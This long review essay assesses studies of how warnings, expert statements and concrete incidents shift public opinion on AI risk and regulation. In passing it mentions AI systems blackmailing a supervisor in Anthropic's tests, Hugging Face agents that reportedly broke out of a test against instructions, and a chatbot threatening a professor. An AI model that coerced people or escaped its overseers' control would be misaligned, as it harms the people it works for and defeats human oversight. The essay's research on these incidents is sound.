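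The packet contained an abstract argument, an expert statement and a concrete example. The abstract argument, that AI systems might deceive people and seek power, came from a Center for AI Safety article. The expert statement came from a New York Times article about the fears of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The concrete example was Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests, including its caveat that the scenario was artificial.

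After reading the alarming packet, people rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues assessed these changes with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. Values above 10 count as strong evidence, and the factor was about 37 for safety testing and about 147,000 for impact on society. People who read neutral articles became slightly more positive on both questions, so the gap between the two groups was about half a point.

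The result was inconclusive on the most relevant question, whether humans might lose control of AI. Agreement fell slightly, from 3.21 before the reading to 3.07 after it, but the researchers asked about different statements each time. They started with mild statements, including that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and then used more extreme ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. People were bound to agree less with the second set unless something had made them more worried.

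The other groups support this reading. Agreement fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points among people who read neutral articles about language models, the technology behind chatbots, and by about 0.7 points among those who read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. It fell by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming packet, so the packet probably did raise their concern about losing control. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so they did not test this.

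These results don't show how much the blackmail story contributed, since Hinton's warning or the general argument could have produced the whole effect. Participants also read seven or eight pages, with comprehension questions after each article, which is far more than most voters will read about an AI incident.

The study also cannot show whom people blame when an AI disobeys. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and the packet barely changed where they ranked users and developers. But the cases were mundane, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants might answer very differently about an AI that blackmails its supervisor.

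In the main part of the study, the other 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either as an agent that thinks and decides or as a tool that people use. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. This suggests that the argument over whether the Hugging Face agents "went rogue" may matter less to the public than what the agents did. The evidence is indirect, though, because nothing went wrong in those articles, and the word "rogue" also implies a judgment about who was at fault.

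*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) covers AI failures more generally, using a survey built on 24 scenarios in which someone uses generative AI. Half the participants read only about the use, and the other half also read about how it failed. Those who read about a failure then judged how likely something similar was to happen in the real world. The others thought of something that could go wrong and judged how likely that was. Because the two groups judged different events, their estimates cannot show whether reading about a failure makes failures seem more likely. Both groups also said who should address the harms of generative AI, and those answers can be compared directly.

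Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) is the only known message test that used the 2026 Hugging Face incident. It was a dial test, in which a focus group turns dials to show its reaction to a script, and it had no control group.

So most of the evidence on concrete examples is about misuse, and there are reasons to expect examples of AI acting against instructions to affect people differently. The obvious remedy for faked videos is to punish the people who make them or restrict the tools they use. An agent that breaks out of a test suggests that its developers cannot reliably control what they build. Hearing about such an incident could make people much more willing to slow AI development, or it could seem too remote from their lives to concern them. It is also unknown whether people discount laboratory demonstrations, or whether anger at the company would raise support for regulation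 even among people who aren't afraid of AI.

An experimenter could answer much of this by describing the same break-in to people in different ways. One group would read that a criminal had directed the AI, another that the AI had acted against its instructions in a real incident, and a third that it had done so in a simulation. A control group would read about something unrelated. Each group would need about 1,600 people, or 6,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two versions. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people for their experiment on party blame, so a study of this size is feasible.

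## Experiments with arguments, catastrophic warnings and expert statements

Warnings of catastrophe have been tested in larger experiments than accounts of AI disobeying its instructions. These warnings raise concern about catastrophe, which contradicts the strong claim that people simply shut out warnings about death. Statements that rely on the authority of experts have smaller or less certain effects. The one large experiment that compared stories with expert information studied US state legislators and found the two about equally effective at getting their attention.

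### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest set of these experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people recruited online. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three studies, and nobody took part in more than one.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, each person in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups, not the tone or political slant.

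In February the researchers asked how likely people thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later decided that this question mixed up different things, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June study included all three questions.

The table shows how reading the catastrophic headlines changed people's answers, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. A dash means the article reports no estimate.

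| Outcome | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause a catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

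People who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe on the five-point scale, in both February and June. That is 0.2 to 0.3 SD if the standard deviation was about 1.1, which is typical for such a scale. The effect on the ten-point scale was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and could be due to chance. Jungherr and colleagues' text on faked videos raised worry about AI in campaigns by 0.39 SD, but the questions differ too much for a fair comparison.

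Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also different from expecting one. The article gives no estimate of whether the headlines made people think a catastrophe within ten years was more likely, or effect sizes for the headlines about immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about immediate harms are the closest thing in these studies to concrete examples, so it would be useful to know whether they changed people's minds more than the headlines about catastrophe did.

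Participants thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than catastrophic ones, even after reading about catastrophe, but they rated the two about equal in impact. A catastrophe should have a much larger impact than an immediate harm such as misinformation, so some participants may have rated its impact low because they doubted it would happen.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. If it is right, people who read catastrophic headlines should become less concerned about immediate harms.

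In February, the treatment group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did. In June, its ratings were about the same as the control group's or slightly higher. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any fall in the June ratings relative to the control group was unlikely to exceed 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, for either the likelihood or the impact of immediate harms.

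The best evidence for the hypothesis is the May result on impact, a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June study did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is small and could be due to chance.

These results suggest that warnings about catastrophic risks don't distract individual readers from more immediate harms. They are weaker evidence about distraction in politics, because participants rated each danger separately and could raise one rating without lowering another. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a story or law about catastrophic risks could displace one about biased hiring software even if voters cared about both. A harder test would ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of danger.

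### Fear and hope

An experiment for a master's degree tested longer arguments on 1,200 Americans, divided into three treatment groups and a control group. Each treatment group read a different article, but all three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. One article covered only these dangers, another was more hopeful and described promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

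The frightening article raised risk perception the most and the hopeful one the least. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 11 points. Those readers were a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low.

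All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and average support was highest among people who read the hopeful one. The differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, but a study with groups of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.15 SD. The frightening article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People may want a pause when they are alarmed, but want a regulator only if they also think regulation would work.

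The study offers some support for that idea. People who felt more fear were more supportive of both regulation and a pause, while people who felt more hope were less supportive of a pause. Support for regulation was also higher among people who thought it would be effective and among those who found the article credible. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear on risk perception. Both fear and hope were associated with a greater intention to read or talk about the subject.

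These findings come from *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a message's effect came from each of the feelings or beliefs that might have produced it. Suppose an article raises fear by an average of 1 point, and people with 1 more point of fear are 0.3 points more supportive of a pause. The analysis multiplies the two figures and attributes 0.3 points of the article's effect to fear.

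Random assignment supports only the first of those figures, because the experimenter assigned people to articles, not to levels of fear. Someone who already distrusted AI would probably feel more afraid while reading and also be more likely to want a pause, even if the fear made no difference. Similarly, people who already favor regulation are likely to say it works. The evidence for differences between articles is therefore stronger than the evidence for what explains them. To test whether belief in regulation matters, an experimenter could give everyone the same article and add a paragraph about successful regulation for half of them.

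The comparisons used only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in more than emotion. The student also measured many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 13-minute talk that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

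The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to their midpoints. The middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which can happen when only a few people cross the 60% line.

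The event had no control group, so it is unclear how much of even the smaller rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt that they ought to give a higher number after an evening with a speaker who hoped to convince them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less convinced than the 89 who answered both, the results overstate the event's effect. Organizers of a popular event could create a control group by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who missed out as well.

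The audience was also unusual because it had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate beforehand was about twice the 24% that Americans gave in the AI Impacts poll. The 70% figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the public thinks or would think after such a talk. People who choose to attend may be easier to persuade than most, but they also start with higher estimates, which leaves less room for an increase.

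The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points, compared with 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The pattern fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that stories about science funding mainly persuaded people who had known little about it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who found the talk surprising may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

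Before-and-after tests of this kind go back to the first wave of news about AI risk. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* surveyed 300 Americans in April 2023, with 50 people for each of several news items. One was a CNN item in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave his reasons for pausing AI experiments. *AI x-risk in the news* adds a 0-to-10 rating of concern, taken before and after each item. These tests had few people per item and no control group, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

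The same series of studies also asked people, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In the first two surveys, 7% and 12% named AI, but the share has since reached 24%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Many more people now know the argument than in 2023, so a message that surprised readers then may be familiar today.

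### Arguments and scenarios for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares an argument with a vivid scenario among 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students who already knew a lot about AI. Some read an excerpt by Russell about how hard it is to give AI the right goals. Others read either part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future, or an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The rest read the baseline magazine article.

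Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the texts. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Some complained about texts that extended past trends into the future, and one dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the study could miss a difference of half a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that experts can't be persuaded or that the argument and the scenario worked equally well. The scenario was also hypothetical, and a real incident might be more persuasive to experts who object to speculation.

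### Expert forecasts about jobs

An expert warning might have more effect if it concerned the reader's own job. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026. Others read the same forecast with the date 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date.

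Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about job losses but did not meaningfully change support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies. Only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable than the forecasts for earlier dates.

This result is some evidence against the theory that personal relevance persuades people. Few risks are more personal than losing one's job, yet hearing that experts thought it might happen within two years hardly affected what people wanted the government to do. People may have doubted that the forecast applied to them, since it named many occupations and could not describe each reader's own. Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants trusted the experts.

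### The pause letter

In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter and its signers' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said yes. The question presented only the signers' side, which may have encouraged people to agree.

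YouGov then tested this by splitting the respondents to another poll into three groups. Support was 58% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% when it mentioned the signers, and 60% when it also mentioned opposition to a pause. Taken at face value, mentioning the signers raised support by about 3 points, but a difference that small could be chance unless each group had around 2,000 people. Support for the version that mentioned the signers but not the opposition was also 8 points lower than in the first poll, so support varied more between the polls than between the wordings.

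Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 Americans a more neutral version later that month. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly explained why others disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition was 25%.

Elsey and Moss suggest their neutral wording may explain the lower figure. But YouGov still found 60% support when its question presented both sides, so wording is probably not the main reason. Elsey and Moss recorded 20% of respondents as neutral, some of whom might have supported a pause if pushed to choose. The two organizations also recruited respondents differently. All these polls found far more support than opposition, and none gives much evidence that support depended on who had signed the letter.

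### Why people rejected the extinction statement

The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 also had majority support. In an early survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked a new sample and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. One explanation could contain several reasons:

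| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which was meant to show how serious the risk was. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some might have accepted a statement that simply called the risk serious. Others preferred to focus on climate change, which they considered more urgent. Elsey and Moss had found the same priorities a little earlier, when only 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction and 42% chose nuclear war.

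Concrete examples could counter some of these objections better than others. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. The Hugging Face incident directly counters the first objection and makes the second look dated. But an incident is unlikely to do much to persuade someone who thinks climate change matters more, or who accepts that AI can do damage but not that it could kill everyone.

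The group that examples could most obviously persuade was also small. People who said that AI was not yet a threat or would remain under control made up at most about 30% of those who disagreed, or less than a tenth of all respondents. Their stated reasons also may not have driven their opinions. Someone who dislikes alarming claims about technology may give whichever objection comes to mind and switch to another when an incident proves it wrong.

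### Scientists and journalists as messengers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested on 2,142 Americans whether the messenger matters, keeping each message the same and changing who delivered it. Participants read either that AI helps the environment, for example by saving energy in buildings, or that it harms the environment by using huge amounts of electricity. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read neither message.

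The content made a large difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the positive one raised it by 21. The drop was 28 points when the negative message came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger had a detectable effect on only one measured outcome, interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, that could easily be chance.

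The experiment is a weaker test of expert authority than it appears, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists. A message from someone with no expertise, or from an AI company's chief executive, might have produced a different result. People may also be willing to believe an environmental claim, such as an energy figure, from almost anyone, whereas a prediction of human extinction is hard to accept without trusting the person who makes it.

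As in the experiments with concrete examples, opinions about the subject of the text changed much more than opinions about policy. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on the 200-point scale. It also made people 11 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the text was about electricity. Specific complaints about AI can therefore damage its general reputation even when they don't describe an AI misbehaving.

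### Stories and expert information sent to legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a rare randomized comparison of stories with expert information about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails contained a story, others contained neutral, factual information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI policy.

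One story gave a concrete example of an AI failure: police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Another was about growing AI competition between the United States and China and did not describe AI doing harm.

Schiff and Schiff counted how often legislators clicked on the links and registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, according to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Emails about ethical problems drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition.

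The 6-point gap between stories and expert information overstates the absolute difference, because both figures are relative to the control group. If 10% of the control group had engaged, 12.8% of legislators sent expert information and 13.4% of those sent stories would have done so. With about 2,400 legislators receiving each kind of email, the margin of error on that 0.6-point difference would be nearly 2 percentage points. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that stories work better than expert information, but it does undermine the assumption that legislators need technical facts before they take an interest.

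The experiment also measured attention rather than agreement. A legislator might open a link about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity and still oppose any new law, and one who was already convinced might not need a webinar. Legislators also differ from ordinary voters because they receive many such emails and have professional reasons to learn about new policy areas. Those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage. Most legislators had probably heard little about AI policy in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the same emails might attract less interest now.

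## Message tests and focus groups run for campaigns

Advocates of stricter AI laws have run their own studies of which messages work. In one, Americans ranked warnings of extinction last of six themes. In another, an account of the Hugging Face incident seemed to convince both conservatives and liberals, whereas warnings from AI executives had left conservatives unconvinced. These studies recorded what people thought of the messages, or how people believed the messages had affected them, so they are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence about what changes minds.

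### What the methods measure

In a *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling) survey, people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. After many rounds with different sets, researchers can rank the messages. The forced choice is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for these surveys, recommends the method for prioritizing messages but notes that the questions leave out any competitive context. This matters for political messages, which also have to persuade people who hear opponents' replies.

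MaxDiff scores measure how compelling a message is only relative to the others in the test. Suppose four messages would raise support for a law by 9, 8, 7 and 6 percentage points, and people could tell exactly how persuasive each one was. They would always pick the fourth as the least compelling, so it would get the lowest possible score even though it works well. Four messages with effects of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points would get the same scores.

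A dial test records a focus group's reaction to each passage of a script, which helps the scriptwriter find the lines that annoy people. But a line may score well because everyone already agreed with it, and the test doesn't measure what people will think the next day. Campaigns also ask people whether a message made them more concerned, which they can answer correctly only if they know how concerned they would have been without it.

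Researchers disagree about whether people can tell which messages are persuasive. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes, and took this as support for using such ratings to plan campaigns. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues, however, that correlations between individuals' ratings and attitudes cannot show which of two messages works better. For example, people who already favor regulation will probably rate any message supporting it highly and also express favorable attitudes afterwards, which produces a correlation even if the top-rated message persuades nobody.

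People rated the dummy argument in the AI Impacts poll far more highly than its effect on their estimates of risk deserved, which suggests that ratings can be a seriously misleading guide to an argument's effect. Copy testing, in which consumers judge advertisements in advance, is not much more reliable. Across 96 matched pairs of print ads, it identified the more effective ad 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

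### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans that the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran on October 20 and 21, 2025. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to learn which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, with four randomly chosen messages in each. On average, each person saw each message about three times, for a total of about 3,500 views per message.

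Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics is an overstatement.

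All three organizations have an interest in the outcome. The paper has no funding statement, but its authors want the public to demand AI regulation and argue that campaigns should start from everyday harms. They hope that laws prompted by, say, suicides linked to chatbots will include safety testing and audits, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that such a campaign might achieve only parental controls. Unusually weak extinction messages would have helped their case, so the test is worth repeating with messages written by people who believe in warning about extinction.

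The paper concludes that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but a low ranking does not show this, because the survey measured neither and had no control group. Randomized experiments are better evidence, and in them warnings of catastrophe raised both concern and support for a pause in AI development. Warnings of extinction can therefore have an effect even if they are less compelling than warnings about jobs.

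There is better support for the narrower claim that extinction is less effective than other themes at getting people to act. In March 2026, a preregistered, randomized British trial measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on various harms from AI after reading about them. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and jobs scored 58. The American test had no environmental theme, so we cannot tell from its ranking whether jobs would have beaten one.

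Neither ranking shows that concrete examples work better than abstract arguments. The messages in the American test differed more in theme than in concreteness. People can easily imagine losing a job to AI, but a message about job losses need not describe anything that has happened. Weapons of mass destruction are remote from most people's lives, but messages about them did better than messages about mental health. The weapons messages are also about death on a huge scale, so reluctance to think about death cannot by itself explain why extinction came last.

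In one message that resembled a personal story, the speaker said that AI had been a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." This message did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Messages about jobs and children also did better when they stressed a risk than when they used storytelling or appealed to what other people think. A single sentence is hardly a fair test of storytelling, but these results don't support the idea that a personal story works better than a plain statement of the danger.

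The poor result for the therapist message also shows how much one message can affect a theme's average. With 1,063 respondents, the score for each message is fairly precise, but each theme's average depends on only three messages, so replacing one could change the ranking, especially in the middle. The result for the theme of children is probably the most reliable, because its three messages scored more alike than those on any other theme.

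The organizations' focus groups give another reason to doubt that the top-ranked theme would produce the most action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, another teenager whose suicide the press had linked to a chatbot. This suggests people remember specific cases, but not that the cases changed their views on regulation. Researchers could find out more by counting what people do, as in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions.

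### AI executives and the Hugging Face incident

The research firm Engagious came closer to comparing an example with an expert statement. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second on August 13 and 20. The script began with current problems such as job losses, data centers and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with six policies.

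In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

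This is the most direct evidence available that a real case of AI acting against instructions can persuade people who dismiss expert warnings. It is somewhat more credible because Engagious had not expected to need an example. The firm had planned to win trust by talking about everyday problems, then use it to introduce catastrophic risks. The result also makes sense if some people doubt expert warnings because they think AI only does what it is told.

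But Engagious did not randomly assign anyone to a script. The second round took place at least two weeks after the first, so its participants had more time to hear other news about AI. Engagious also made other changes to the script. It dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants had resisted because they didn't think it was happening to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction or Hollywood. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive to the rest of the script.

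Engagious didn't publish scores or group sizes. Focus groups are usually small, so a few talkative people could have shaped the result, and hearing others gasp at a story may make participants more alarmed than they would be alone. Repeated questions can also exaggerate a message's effect. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* found larger apparent effects in experiments that measure the same people's opinions again after each message than in experiments that give different messages to different people.

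The choice of experts also matters, because conservatives may distrust Musk, Altman and Amodei in particular, or wonder why people who fear AI keep building it. Independent scientists or military officers might have convinced them. Engagious compared one dramatic incident with statements by three controversial executives, which is much narrower than comparing examples with expert statements in general.

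The incident's effect on support for policy is also unclear. In the first round, participants backed all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers. If support was already high, the Hugging Face story could not have raised it much. The story may still have made people care more about the policies, but a dial test does not measure that.

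Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. They worried more than liberals about China and other countries using American chips against the United States. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that regulation would work because they thought companies might ignore it or the government might enforce it badly.

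In the second round, participants compared the Hugging Face story to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the script's mention of Hollywood gave them a familiar reference point. Such films may help people imagine an AI out of control, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* warns that they can also make the danger seem like fantasy. In these groups, the comparison apparently worked in the script's favor because something from the movies had really happened.

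The published summary does not name a client or funder. It was evidently written for people who favor regulation, since it calls the script for their side "pro-safety" and describes a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails. Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised great improvements in health, food production and the economy, but participants found many of its claims hard to believe. AI companies would presumably write a more convincing one. Nobody has tested how persuasive the Hugging Face story remains when a company replies that the damage was small and it has fixed the problem.

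### Self-reported change and a missing control group

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study as a course project, apparently without outside funding. Its results are impressive but almost impossible to interpret. In the study, 100 Americans each spent an average of three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about these risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

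Everyone in the study read a warning about AI, so there was no control group. If 60% of a control group had also reported more concern after reading about something harmless, such as AI-made music, the effect of the warnings would be 19 percentage points. Participants could easily guess which answer Wilson hoped for, and 20 of them were friends and family. Wilson recruited the other 80 online for $125.71, so adding a control group of 25 would have cost about $40.

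People are also bad at judging how much information has changed their opinions. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) asked people whether a piece of information made them more or less supportive of a politician or policy, then compared the answers with the results of randomized experiments. The two pointed in opposite directions in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects other numbers but leaves this count unchanged. Some of the mismatches are probably due to chance, because several of the true effects were close to zero.

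One example concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among Democrats, 87% said the accusation made them less likely to support him. But Democrats who read a profile that mentioned it supported him about as much as those who read the same profile without it, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Most Republicans said the accusation made no difference, but reading about it lowered their support by 2 points on a 7-point scale.

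Graham and Coppock attribute part of this error to *response substitution*, in which people use a question about change to express the opinion they already hold. Someone who has worried about AI for years may answer "more concerned" after reading a warning because the survey has no option for "very concerned already". The bias could be especially large for AI, since many Americans were worried before they saw any message.

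Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion and then asking what it would have been if they had not known the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of this method in which 17% of people reported more concern about COVID because of a new variant, compared with 39% of those asked the usual question about change. If Wilson's figure shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 79% to about 34%. The ratio for AI could be very different, but most people in the AI Impacts poll did not change their estimates after reading an argument, so it is hard to believe that Wilson's texts changed the views of four people in five.

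Wilson reports a Cohen's *f* of 0.228 for concern, which measures how much average concern differed between the groups that read the four texts. Wilson interprets this as a moderate effect of the reading material, but *f* would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same amount, however large. With four groups of 25, chance alone would produce an *f* of about 0.16 on average. Neither the differences in concern nor those in support for regulation were statistically significant.

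The ranking of the texts does not favor real examples. The largest average increase in reported concern came from a hypothetical story in which humans gradually lose control of AI. The smallest came from an explanation of why AI systems pursue goals too literally, although it described several real cases, including a Microsoft chatbot that threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor. But the explanation was also more technical than the story, and chance could account for the whole difference between them.

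### How much the choice of message matters

Campaigners' experience is a poor substitute for message tests. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Their predictions were barely better than chance and no better than those of members of the public. So if campaigners agreed that incidents persuade better than warnings, their agreement would be weak evidence for that claim.

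Messages may also differ less in effect than campaigners hope. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 randomized experiments in which 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had access to every experiment in the archive, so campaigns could not hide failures. The table shows the average effect of the ads on vote choice and how much the true effects of individual ads varied around that average.

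| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

Even in 2018, when the ads varied most, a typical ad was within 1.5 points of the average. An experimenter would need about 17,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between two ads, so a focus group is far too small to detect one. The differences can still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, because an ad that is 50% more persuasive than average wins 50% more votes for the same money.

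Hewitt and colleagues also tested features popularly thought to make an ad persuasive, such as a negative tone, new facts, appeals to emotion or testimonials. None predicted success well, and features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. The October 2025 ranking of AI themes could likewise be out of date, since it predates the Hugging Face incident. The team also concluded that campaigns should spend more on testing, but several members worked for Swayable, the company that ran the experiments, so they had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

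Research on health messages has found something similar. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a randomized test of four COVID messages, chosen from several that people had rated as more persuasive than a control message. All four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. If AI is similar, almost any competent warning will raise concern, and whether the warning describes an incident or makes an argument will matter much less.

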